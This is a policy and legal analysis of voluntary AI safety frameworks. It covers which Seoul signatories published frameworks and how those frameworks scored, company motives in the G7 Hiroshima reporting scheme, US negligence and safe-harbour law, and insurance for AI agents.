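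The general limit suggested in METR's template is below the level of the best models of early 2024, and many open-weight models now exceed it. A developer that raised the limit to match today's best models would keep the rules easy to follow, but would lose the reason for thinking that a model below the limit is harmless. It could instead raise only the general limit, leaving the limits on weapons and hacking tests unchanged. METR describes its templates as illustrations, not recommendations.

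Cohere, which publishes the weights of some of its language models, wrote its own framework. The framework excludes radiological and nuclear risks and the risk of a model acting autonomously or copying itself. Cohere says it left these out because research on them is immature and often lacks a clear account of how harm would happen. This criticism is fair for some of the research, but a company can respond by running an inexpensive test and publishing the result, which is roughly the approach in METR's template.

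### Who kept the Seoul promise

Most of the frameworks exist because companies promised to publish them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it considered intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below an intolerable level. METR had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and the first developer adopted one that September.

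METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that published a framework and six that signed but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two other signatories published something different, with IBM summarising its existing practices and Samsung publishing a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR's count dates from late 2025. Stelling and colleagues, whose paper covers events up to February 2026, name the same six. A company may have published since then, but there is no newer count for late 2026.

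The table divides the 20 signatories into two groups by whether they were best known for models with downloadable weights when the frameworks were due. The division is a judgement call, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also release some open models, and Meta has since released closed ones.

| | Published a framework | Had not published one |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly open-weight | Cohere, G42, Meta, Nvidia | 01.AI, IBM, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |
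| Mainly closed, or other | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection, Samsung |

Four of the ten open-weight developers had published a framework, compared with eight of the other ten. With so few companies, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six even if publishing had nothing to do with open weights. Company size and country may matter more. Three of the six open-weight developers without a framework are Chinese, and none of the twelve companies that published one is Chinese.

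A company that hasn't published a framework may still do safety work. Mistral signed the EU code, so it may have given the AI Office a framework without publishing it. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed domestic industry alliance, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. The signatories promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but has not published the results.

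The missing frameworks still matter because the companies promised to publish them. A company that tests in private may be careful, but outsiders cannot tell what result would make it withhold a model.

### How good the published frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve published frameworks commit companies to little, with a median score of 18%. A framework that matched the highest score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve greatly by copying what at least one of them already promises. Even that framework would fall well short of standards drawn from aviation and nuclear power.

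Some of the low scores are due to words such as "may" and "as appropriate". Many frameworks use them when describing important decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can't predict what the company will do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Open-weight developers did only slightly worse than the others, as averages calculated from the published scores show.

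| Part of the framework | Cohere, G42, Meta and Nvidia | The other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 15% | 17% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 15% | 18% |
| Treating risks | 18% | 22% |
| Governance | 21% | 23% |
| Overall | 17% | 20% |

The overall gap comes from Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%). The other six companies in their group average 15.5%, below the open-weight group. G42, an Emirati company, scored highest of the open-weight developers at 24%, but SaferAI, which produced the study, had helped write G42's framework. Leaving G42 out lowers the open-weight average to 15%. The largest gap between the groups is in treating risks, as one would expect, since open-weight developers give up filters and monitoring. With only four open-weight companies, though, this may be a coincidence.

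Meta's result shows that a developer can describe danger well without having strong safeguards. Meta scored 41% for modelling how risks might develop, the best of the twelve, because its framework sets out specific scenarios, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help. These scenarios are as useful for an open model as for a closed one, because testers can use them to decide what to look for before release.

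Some companies weakened their frameworks or did not follow them. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published that August, contained no such thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share results. This looks like decoupling, which a reader of the framework alone would have missed.

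Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader rating, gives some idea of whether having a framework predicts careful conduct. It ranked Anthropic first and Meta fourth, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and last-placed Mistral. Of those three, only xAI appears among the companies with published frameworks. The institute counts frameworks towards its grades, so the two are bound to be related to some extent. Neither rating measures how often people use a company's models to cause harm, and nobody collects that information for downloaded models.

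### The campaign for open weights and the motives behind the frameworks

In July 2026, the Trump administration was debating how to respond to rapidly improving Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other companies published a letter supporting open weights. Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that five of the signatories (Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral and Reflection) develop models and already publish weights. Nvidia argued that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity.

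Eleven days later, officials presented the plan that exempts open-weight models. The campaign may have helped, but the timing doesn't prove it, because officials had been working on the plan since June and the White House adviser David Sacks had publicly championed open weights.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control, while Nvidia can gain business from every additional model that needs chips. A limit on open weights would therefore reduce Nvidia's sales even if it never applied to Nvidia's own Nemotron models. This gives Nvidia a reason to show officials that open-weight developers can be responsible, and its risk assessment and signature on the Joint Commitment both serve that purpose.

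For most of the other campaigners, the wish to pre-empt regulation explains signing the letter better than it explains any safety framework. Of the five model developers that signed, only Meta is on METR's list of companies with a framework, and Mistral had promised one but not published it. In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, firms restrain themselves when that is cheaper than fighting a law. A letter costs almost nothing, and if it is enough to prevent a restriction, a company has no need to offer restraint as well. The exemption further weakens the motive to pre-empt regulation, unless developers expect the government to change its mind after an accident.

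Companies probably published many of the Seoul frameworks for the sake of legitimacy. Meta, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in February 2025, as the Paris summit approached. A company with a public promise, a deadline and respected peers had good reason to publish something. Nobody had set a minimum standard, so a short and cautious document was enough. The low scores fit this explanation, as does the failure of several smaller signatories to publish anything, since few outsiders seem to have held it against them.

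Signalling is the explanation that best fits Thinking Machines. The company was new and had no record of releasing models safely. It spent money, or at least time, on scrutiny and then described the tests in detail. Open weights also make such claims more believable than a closed developer's. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can download Inkling and repeat the fine-tuning study, so a false result could embarrass the company. A buyer of a closed model usually has to trust the developer or the testers it gave access to.

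A growing developer may also be preparing for laws that do not yet apply to it. In June 2026, Reflection signed a $6.3 billion deal for computing power, which it could use to train a model above SB 53's threshold. If it does, and its revenue then passes $500 million, it will have to publish a framework and follow it. Writing one earlier would let the company find out which of its promises it can keep before California can fine it for breaking them.

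## The G7 reporting framework: what participating firms say about their motives

Outsiders usually have to infer why a company such as Nvidia or Thinking Machines adopted a safety policy. In 2025, three researchers in Japan instead asked people at 11 companies why their companies had joined the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) reporting framework, a voluntary scheme in which organisations publish how they manage AI risks.

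### A public questionnaire that nobody marks

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, during Japan's presidency. The group agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on their systems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025. The first version had 39 questions on topics such as risk evaluation, security, incident management and the marking of AI-generated content. Participants answered in their own words, at any length, and the OECD published the answers in full.

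According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers. Organisations that commit to the code and complete a report can display their logos on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand", which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. The OECD can remove a participant whose conduct contradicts its report, but somebody else would probably have to find the contradiction. Filing a report is therefore about as easy for a careless firm as for a careful one.

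### Who files a report

By 19 November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports under the first version of the framework and 35 under the second. Only five of the 35 came from companies that had published a frontier safety framework: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Other filers include telecommunications companies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean school, Fayston Preparatory School, which has filed twice.

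*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 large organisations among the first 24 participants, along with three medium-sized ones and three with fewer than ten employees. One of the smallest, the German consultancy Data Privacy and AI, used its nine-page report to describe how it advises clients. Another, MGOIT in Romania, filed 22 pages, more than twice as many as Bogen and colleagues list for Anthropic. TELUS Digital, a large Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

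The second version, launched in Paris in May 2026, is meant to attract more such participants. OECD (2026) describes it as extending the framework beyond large model developers, particularly to small and medium-sized firms. It has separate questions for those who develop models, build applications or deploy them. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the launch announcement (OECD 2026), but fewer than half had a published report by 19 November. Mistral was among those without a report, although it had helped to develop the original questionnaire. It had also missed its Seoul deadline for a safety framework. Some organisations may still file, since the OECD's next analysis will include reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

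Nine of the 25 organisations that used the first version, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again under their own names, although the rules call for a new report every 12 months.

Participation also seems to follow the G7 presidency. Japan, which started the process, supplied nine of the first 25 reports, and France supplied none. After the launch under France's presidency, ten of the 35 new reports came from French organisations. Germany's total fell from two to one, so the simpler form, which might have attracted small firms anywhere, does not seem to explain the French increase. French officials and business groups probably recruited local firms. A firm that joins because its government is promoting a scheme may want to look like a good national participant, which fits the legitimacy motive, or may find the invitation hard to refuse.

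### What people at 11 companies said

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) approached all 19 organisations in the first group. Seven Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and four American ones (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) agreed to online interviews in April and May 2025. Each company's interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and was usually with the person who had drafted its report. Interviewees spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised them anonymity.

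The interviewees had five audiences in mind. For each audience, the table adds the closest of the four motives for opting in. These pairings are an interpretation, not a finding of the study.

| Audience | What interviewees hoped to gain | Closest motive |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | Recognition as leaders who follow global norms | Legitimacy |
| Governments and regulators | Trust, influence over new rules, and a way to show they were ready for oversight | Anticipating regulation |
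| Business customers and partners | Information for purchasing decisions, and clarity about contracts and responsibility for risks | Signalling, with some concern about liability |
| The general public | Trust and a stronger brand | Legitimacy |
| Their own employees | Better coordination and awareness of AI governance | None of the four |

Ema and colleagues did not count how many companies gave each reason, but they attribute the outward-facing aims to "some" or "a number of" interviewees and the internal benefits to "many". The internal benefits may still not have been a common reason for joining, because several participants had not expected them, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Those benefits might, however, persuade a company to file again.

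Some interviewees hoped that the framework would overlap enough with national laws to save them from reporting the same things twice. Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, made a similar case in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), where she called fragmented regulation "the real threat". The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports an analysis of the framework's second version by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, which found that 80% of the questions concern matters covered by the EU's AI rules, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules. Companies that already comply with the EU rules can reuse their evidence, and those that expect to fall under the rules later can use the questionnaire as practice.

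Ema and colleagues do not mention any company that joined to prevent a law or to prepare a defence in court, but few employees would volunteer either motive to a researcher. A company that wants to influence new rules may want to weaken them.

### How far to trust the stated motives

The person who drafts a report may not know why executives approved it. Scheduling problems meant that some interviews included several companies at once, which could have made people less candid. In a few cases the researchers spoke only to someone at a company's Japanese branch.

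Every interviewee had chosen to join the framework and then to talk about it. Companies that considered joining and declined might have said that customers did not care, or that their lawyers objected. Without them, the interviews can't show which motives distinguish participants from non-participants. For example, a company that joined to please a customer may have faced the same customer demand as one that stayed out.

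The interviewers also wanted the framework to succeed. They proposed an annual summit in Hiroshima, a logo for participants and a campaign to interest investors, and planned to suggest a better questionnaire. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD summary of their findings, calls the scheme "a quiet revolution in AI transparency". Their enthusiasm probably made them more receptive to respectable motives, but they did report that interviewees found some questions unclear, repetitive or too long. Several interviewees also said that neither their colleagues nor outsiders understood why the framework mattered. If they were right, a report could have done little for a company's reputation in 2025, and companies that joined to win public trust were counting on the framework becoming better known.

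The companies' reaction to scoring reveals more about their motives than their stated aims do. In June 2025 the researchers showed a sample ranking to Japanese officials, other experts and most of the interviewees at a meeting in Tokyo. Some participants objected strongly. A company trying to signal its safety to buyers should welcome comparison, so the objections count against that motive, at least for those companies. But the objectors had a fair point, because a crude score could penalise a company for describing its problems candidly. Ema and colleagues suggested leaving audits to separate schemes, which could check claims without ranking every company on one scale. How a company responds to an offer of such an audit would be a better test of its motives.

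### Large firms and small firms

The interviews do not show how small firms' motives differ from those of large ones, because all 11 companies were large by Bogen and colleagues' classification. The researchers could not interview any of the five small or medium-sized organisations among the first 19 participants, in some cases because the organisation did not reply.

Bogen and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, offer indirect evidence. They read the 24 reports published by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, civil society representatives and staff at major companies. They shared the survey through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and also sought responses from organisations that knew of the framework but had not filed a report.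 They received 110 responses, most often from researchers. Respondents were probably more interested in AI governance than most, yet about half knew of the framework only in general terms.

Small developers tended to describe technical strengths such as testing in detail but say little about who was responsible for decisions. Some cited many standards, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest. Others mixed useful information with promotion. Large AI developers often linked to their existing safety policies and model documentation instead of answering in the report.

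These patterns suggest that a small firm has more to gain from being listed, which fits the signalling motive. Customers already know Microsoft, but a consultancy with fewer than ten employees can appear beside it on the OECD's website and show a client that it understands the subject. However, the evidence comes from how the firms wrote, and a small firm might cite many standards because it follows them.

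### What the reports are worth to firms and readers

Bogen and colleagues found that preparing a report could help a company clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. The external benefits they describe include public trust, a better reputation with customers and potential recruits, and a chance to shape later rules. They also asked survey participants whether completing the questionnaire had encouraged changes to internal policy, but the study does not report how many said yes. A company could find the exercise useful for organising its paperwork without making any product safer.

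Customers would struggle to use the reports to choose a supplier. Thirteen of the 24 reports described company-wide policies, one focused on particular models, and ten did some of both. Eight participants wrote mainly as developers, six wrote mainly as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, so a customer comparing two suppliers might not be able to tell one's plans from the other's established practices. The reports described red-teaming and other safety tests but rarely gave error rates or results.

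Companies confirmed that they had a privacy policy but said little about what was in it, partly because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking how. The second version of the questionnaire combines tick-box answers with written descriptions, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026). This makes it easier to count how many organisations claim a practice, but it also makes false claims even easier to make, because ticking a box takes less effort than writing a paragraph.

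Bogen and colleagues recommend that participants disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, and that governments and large customers consider reports when awarding contracts. The second recommendation would be risky without the first, because it would reward firms for unchecked claims. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all filed reports, donate to Brookings, and one of the researchers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared. Brookings says donations did not influence the findings, and the study's criticisms of large developers give that claim some support.

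### How staff can use a commitment that executives made for show

A company's motive for joining does not determine how its employees use the commitment. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, on concerns such as fairness, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave work on these concerns lower priority than developing and releasing products. Employees responded by looking for arguments that managers would accept, including reputation, customer demand, and laws that already applied or might soon.

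Expected regulation was a strong argument for safety work because it made the work a business requirement rather than an ethical option. An employee asking for a larger testing budget could say that the company would soon need the results to sell in Europe. The argument worked particularly well in companies with established legal and compliance departments, which already had senior managers' attention.

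The review is about laws, so extending its finding to voluntary commitments is an inference, though a plausible one. Suppose an executive approves a HAIP report mainly so that the company will appear alongside OpenAI. The employee drafting it wants to write that the company tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release but, after asking each team, learns that two skip the tests. The company can leave out the claim, publish something false, or pay for the missing tests. If it pays and publishes the claim, a manager who later wants to skip testing to meet a launch date will have to explain to the company's lawyers why a public statement is no longer true, and the company will face the questionnaire again a year later.

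The executive may still care only about appearances, but ignoring the policy has become more awkward. Meyer and Rowan also expected organizations to put some real effort into structures they adopt for appearance. The interviews offer some support for the first step. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the questionnaire to other departments and coordinate their answers, so at least in those companies, someone had to ask colleagues what they did.

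A vague commitment is much less useful to staff than a specific one. A promise to complete a named test might help an engineer who wants to delay a release, whereas "We take privacy seriously" would not. The company also needs employees whose job is to raise the issue and managers who cannot easily ignore them. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups provided less support than large technology companies, and a firm with eight employees may have nobody in either role. If Robert Gruendel's allegations about Figure AI are true, he could not protect his own roadmap even as head of product safety.

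Public commitments can also replace the safety work they describe. Deng and colleagues cite studies of companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, and of employees who feared that their own reviews were becoming box-ticking. A manager who refuses to pay for more testing can point to the published report as proof that the company already takes safety seriously.

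Most of the evidence in the review is also self-reported. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia, whereas most of the companies Ema and colleagues interviewed were Japanese. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which has filed reports under both versions of the framework. Sixteen organisations have now done so, and researchers could ask these organisations' safety staff for records of any new test, hire or delayed release that resulted from the first report.

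## What adopting a framework does to a firm's legal liability

A company that publishes a G7 report or a safety framework creates evidence that lawyers can use for or against the company. The United States is a useful example because its courts have long decided disputes about voluntary precautions. Many of the rules are state law, so the details vary by state.

### Industry practice as evidence of care

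Most American lawsuits over accidents allege *negligence*. The injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. To decide what reasonable care required, judges and juries often look at what other firms in the industry do. A firm that took the usual precautions has a good argument that it was careful, but a court can still find it negligent.

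The leading case concerns two tugboats, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*. In March 1928 each was towing three coal barges along the Atlantic coast, and each lost one in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed a forecast that would have sent them into shelter. Four other tows had already gone in after an earlier, milder forecast. The tugs' owner could fairly say that radios were not standard equipment, because only one towing company supplied them.

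In *The Tj Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking radio receivers even though the industry had not generally adopted them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges badly needed weather warnings. Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a database entry on later citations, lists a 1999 train derailment case in which an Ohio appeals court quoted the decision.

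The ruling also gives firms a reason to keep up with their more careful rivals. Hand noted that some tugs did carry radios, and concluded that "they were right, and the others too slack". If Agility and a few competitors fit their humanoids with a controlled stop, a person injured by a humanoid without one could cite those robots as evidence that the precaution was practical. When one firm opts in, it can therefore increase the legal risk for firms that stay out.

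The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, takes the same position in its Restatement of Torts, a summary of injury law that courts often follow. Under the third Restatement, following industry custom is evidence that a firm was careful, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence that it was careless, but neither is conclusive.

Courts generally give a consensus standard more weight if it was written with the particular danger in mind. A firm that applies a standard outside the standard's scope may therefore get less protection than it expects. If a humanoid robot falls on a shopper, its maker could show that it followed ISO 10218, but the shopper's lawyer could reply that the standard covers industrial sites and does not fully address balance. The maker would have a stronger defense if it could show that it had also assessed the risk of falling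 and acted on the result.

### Safe harbours in Ohio, Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour offers more certainty because it specifies in advance which frameworks count. According to *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs* (Perlov, 2019), Ohio became the first state to encourage cybersecurity this way in 2018. If hackers steal personal information from a business and the victims sue it for lacking reasonable security, the business can defeat the claim by proving it had a qualifying security programme.

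The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1354.02 Safe harbor requirements* (2018) requires a written programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The business must also comply with its own programme.

Dickinson Wright's *An Ounce of Prevention is Worth a Pound of Cure* explains that the law is voluntary and covers any business that handles personal information. A firm can therefore gain legal protection by following a framework it is otherwise free to ignore. It doesn't have to tell the public that it follows the framework, and can produce its records if someone sues.

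Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* notes that the Ohio defence does not apply to claims that a business broke a contract or a statute. The business must also prove that it met every requirement, which may be difficult because many frameworks are general, change often and have no formal certification.

Texas has applied the same idea to AI, but its law offers much less protection. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026 (Blank Rome, *New AI Regulations Come into Play with the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence*). It forbids developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate, impair constitutional rights or incite harmful or criminal acts (Davis Polk, *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, 2025). Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, puts the maximum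 fine at $200,000 for a violation that a firm fails to correct within 60 days of notice.

A firm accused of violating the Texas law has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks. Modulos, another software vendor, says a firm also has a defence if it discovers the violation through its own testing.

In Texas, adopting the NIST framework protects a business only against claims under this Act, which the state's attorney general enforces. Mondaq advises businesses that adoption "offers legal protection", but it does not stop an injured person from suing for negligence. The state must also prove intent, so a firm that discriminates by accident has not broken the Act and does not need the defence. A firm whose products are far from the prohibited uses gains almost nothing from adoption except records that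 might help it show reasonable care in another case.

Colorado abandoned its version before it took effect. The state's 2024 AI Act included legal defences and would have required many firms to run risk-management programmes aligned with the NIST framework or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI (LawFuel). Legislators postponed the Act until 30 June 2026, then replaced it with a law that drops the programme requirement and the defences (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

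### Doing a voluntary safety task badly

American law does not usually require a firm to protect strangers from dangers it did not create. But a firm that starts protecting them can be liable if it does so carelessly.

The Sixth Circuit's *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930) concerned a train that hit a truck at a busy Cleveland crossing and injured a passenger named Stewart. The railway employed a watchman there, although no statute or ordinance required one. As the train approached, the watchman was in or just outside his shanty, and he gave no warning until it was too late. Stewart knew that the railway kept a watchman and took his absence to mean it was safe to cross.

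The railway had chosen to take the precaution, but the court held that it still owed Stewart a duty because Stewart knew about the practice and had learned to rely on it, according to Casebriefs, a website that summarises cases for law students. A third judge agreed with the result but did not think the duty should depend on what the traveller knew.

Under a similar rule in the Restatement, a firm that carelessly performs a voluntary safety task can be liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the danger or if someone was hurt because people relied on the task.

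Few people read a developer's safety framework, so most victims of an AI system could not claim they had relied on it. But a warehouse worker who walks up to a humanoid robot because its maker says it will stop for people is in much the same position as Stewart. A firm that ends a precaution should warn the people who rely on it, as DJI did when it announced that its app would warn pilots instead of blocking their flights.

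### Breaking a public promise

Federal and state laws prohibit businesses from deceiving customers, and securities laws prohibit companies from misleading investors. A company that had no duty to take a precaution can therefore be held liable for falsely saying that it took one.

The Ninth Circuit's *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Tech., Inc.* (2024) shows how much a promise can matter. YOLO made a Snapchat add-on for sending anonymous messages and marketed it mainly to teenagers. It told users that it would ban them for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. Three children, and the estate of a fourth who had died by suicide, sued after severe harassment. They alleged that YOLO never carried out its threats and could not have done so, because it had at most ten staff for ten million active users.

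The court rejected the claim that an anonymous app for teenagers was inherently dangerous, because Section 230, a federal law, shields online services from liability for what their users post. It let the plaintiffs pursue only their claim that YOLO had misled them, because the duty in that claim came from YOLO's own promise.

The trial judge found the promise too vague and dismissed the case in May 2026, even though YOLO had stopped defending itself. *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* (Goldman, 2026), a blog post critical of the appeals court, quotes the judge's reasoning that terms such as "harassing messages" and "inappropriate usage" were too subjective to enforce, unlike a claim that a moisturiser is oil-free. The judge also thought that YOLO had been threatening bullies, not making a promise to their victims. The plaintiffs can appeal.

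A judge made a similar distinction in the case against SolarWinds, a software company that suffered a major hack in 2020. Its website carried a security statement describing its password rules, access controls and use of NIST's cybersecurity framework. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company in October 2023 for misleading investors.

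*SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the judge dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "corporate puffery", or talk too general for investors to rely on, but let the claims about the security statement continue. The law firm Jenner & Block lists compliance with the NIST framework among the statements at issue, so a company can be sued for saying it has adopted a voluntary framework.

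The SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds had carried out many of the practices it described, including using the NIST framework. It dropped the case in November 2025 without a penalty. SolarWinds had still spent two years defending its specific statements, while its vaguer ones caused it no trouble after the first ruling. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall to the* says companies can take comfort from the court's treatment of "non-specific marketing statements" if other courts agree.

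Neither case ended with a company paying for a broken promise, so the risk may be smaller than a cautious lawyer would suggest. Companies can't always avoid this risk by staying silent, because since December 2023 American public companies have had to report material cyber incidents and describe how they manage cyber risks.

### When a promise pays

Unless a statute such as California's SB 53 requires a framework, a firm can decide whether to adopt one and how precisely to describe it, and each decision affects the other.

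Suppose that a firm has a 5% chance each year of facing a lawsuit over a serious injury, and that losing would cost $10 million. Without a framework, it would lose 60% of the time:

0.05 × 0.60 × $10 million = $300,000 a year.

If a firm follows a framework, it has better evidence of care and loses only 40% of lawsuits, which reduces the expected cost to $200,000. Following the framework costs $50,000 a year.

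The firm may also face a claim that it broke its promise, which would cost it $2 million. The chance of a claim each year is 10% if the firm makes a specific promise and breaks it. If it keeps the promise, the chance is 1%, because careful firms still make mistakes and may have to defend themselves even when they have made none. If the promise is vague, the chance is 0.1% whatever the firm does.

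| What the firm does | Injury claims | Claims about the promise | Cost of following the framework | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | $300,000 | $0 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Follows it, promises specifics | $200,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $270,000 |
| Follows it, promises vaguely | $200,000 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $252,000 |
| Ignores it, promises specifics | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
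| Ignores it, promises vaguely | $300,000 | $2,000 | $0 | $302,000 |

On liability grounds alone, adopting a framework pays if

fall in expected injury costs > cost of following it + expected cost of claims about the promise.

If the firm makes a specific promise, it saves $100,000 and spends $70,000, so adoption pays. Adoption would lose money if following the framework cost more than $80,000 a year. If a strong safe harbour reduced the firm's chance of losing to 10%, expected injury costs would be $50,000, and the firm could spend up to $230,000 a year on following the framework without losing money.

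Vague wording saves the careful firm another $18,000. In a negligence case, the firm's conduct matters more than its announcements, and it can prove its conduct from internal records. A specific public promise therefore adds risk without much protection. Vague wording saves the firm that ignores its framework far more, $198,000 a year compared with a specific promise.

That difference can make a specific promise a separating signal. Suppose customers would pay an extra $100,000 a year to a firm that made specific promises. A careful firm would make them, because being specific costs it only $18,000 more than being vague. A careless firm would not make a promise it meant to break. It also would not make one and keep it if, say, reorganising its work to follow the framework cost $250,000 a year, because its total cost would then be $470,000.

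If customers don't reward specific promises, both firms will choose vague ones. This may partly explain why Stelling and colleagues found so many uses of "may" and "as appropriate" in frontier safety frameworks, though developers may also hedge because they cannot predict what future models will require.

The example leaves out any injuries that the framework prevents. Counting them would strengthen the case for adopting it. The example also assumes that outsiders discover few broken promises, but lawsuits by insiders, such as the one against Figure AI, could reveal more of them.

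### What insurers do with AI standards

An insurance discount could be a more immediate incentive to adopt a framework than a defence in court, because a firm pays for insurance every year, whether or not anyone sues it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, is trying to provide such a discount. It certifies and insures AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as moving money or answering customers' calls.

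AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, contains more than 50 controls in areas such as safety, security and privacy. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an accredited auditor reviews each certified agent once a year and AIUC retests it every quarter. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the price and availability of AIUC's insurance depend directly on audit results.

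Rune Kvist, AIUC's co-founder, said certified AI systems could get better insurance terms, much as drivers with airbags get cheaper car insurance (Fortune, 2025). He was not reporting a measured discount. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

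Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, sees a conflict of interest in this arrangement. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. He compares this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That incentive is a better safeguard than most certifiers can offer, if AIUC bears a substantial share of those losses.

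Most insurance for AI agents does not yet depend on a standard. AIUC estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to agents is in conventional policies that neither include nor exclude it (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). A firm with such a policy may already have cover without adopting a standard, although its insurer might dispute a claim.

A standard form introduced in January 2026 lets insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers have instead added explicit AI cover. In November, Cowbell began selling a separate policy for small and medium-sized firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). As exclusions spread, more firms will have to ask for AI cover, and insurers will be able to ask what standards those firms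 follow.

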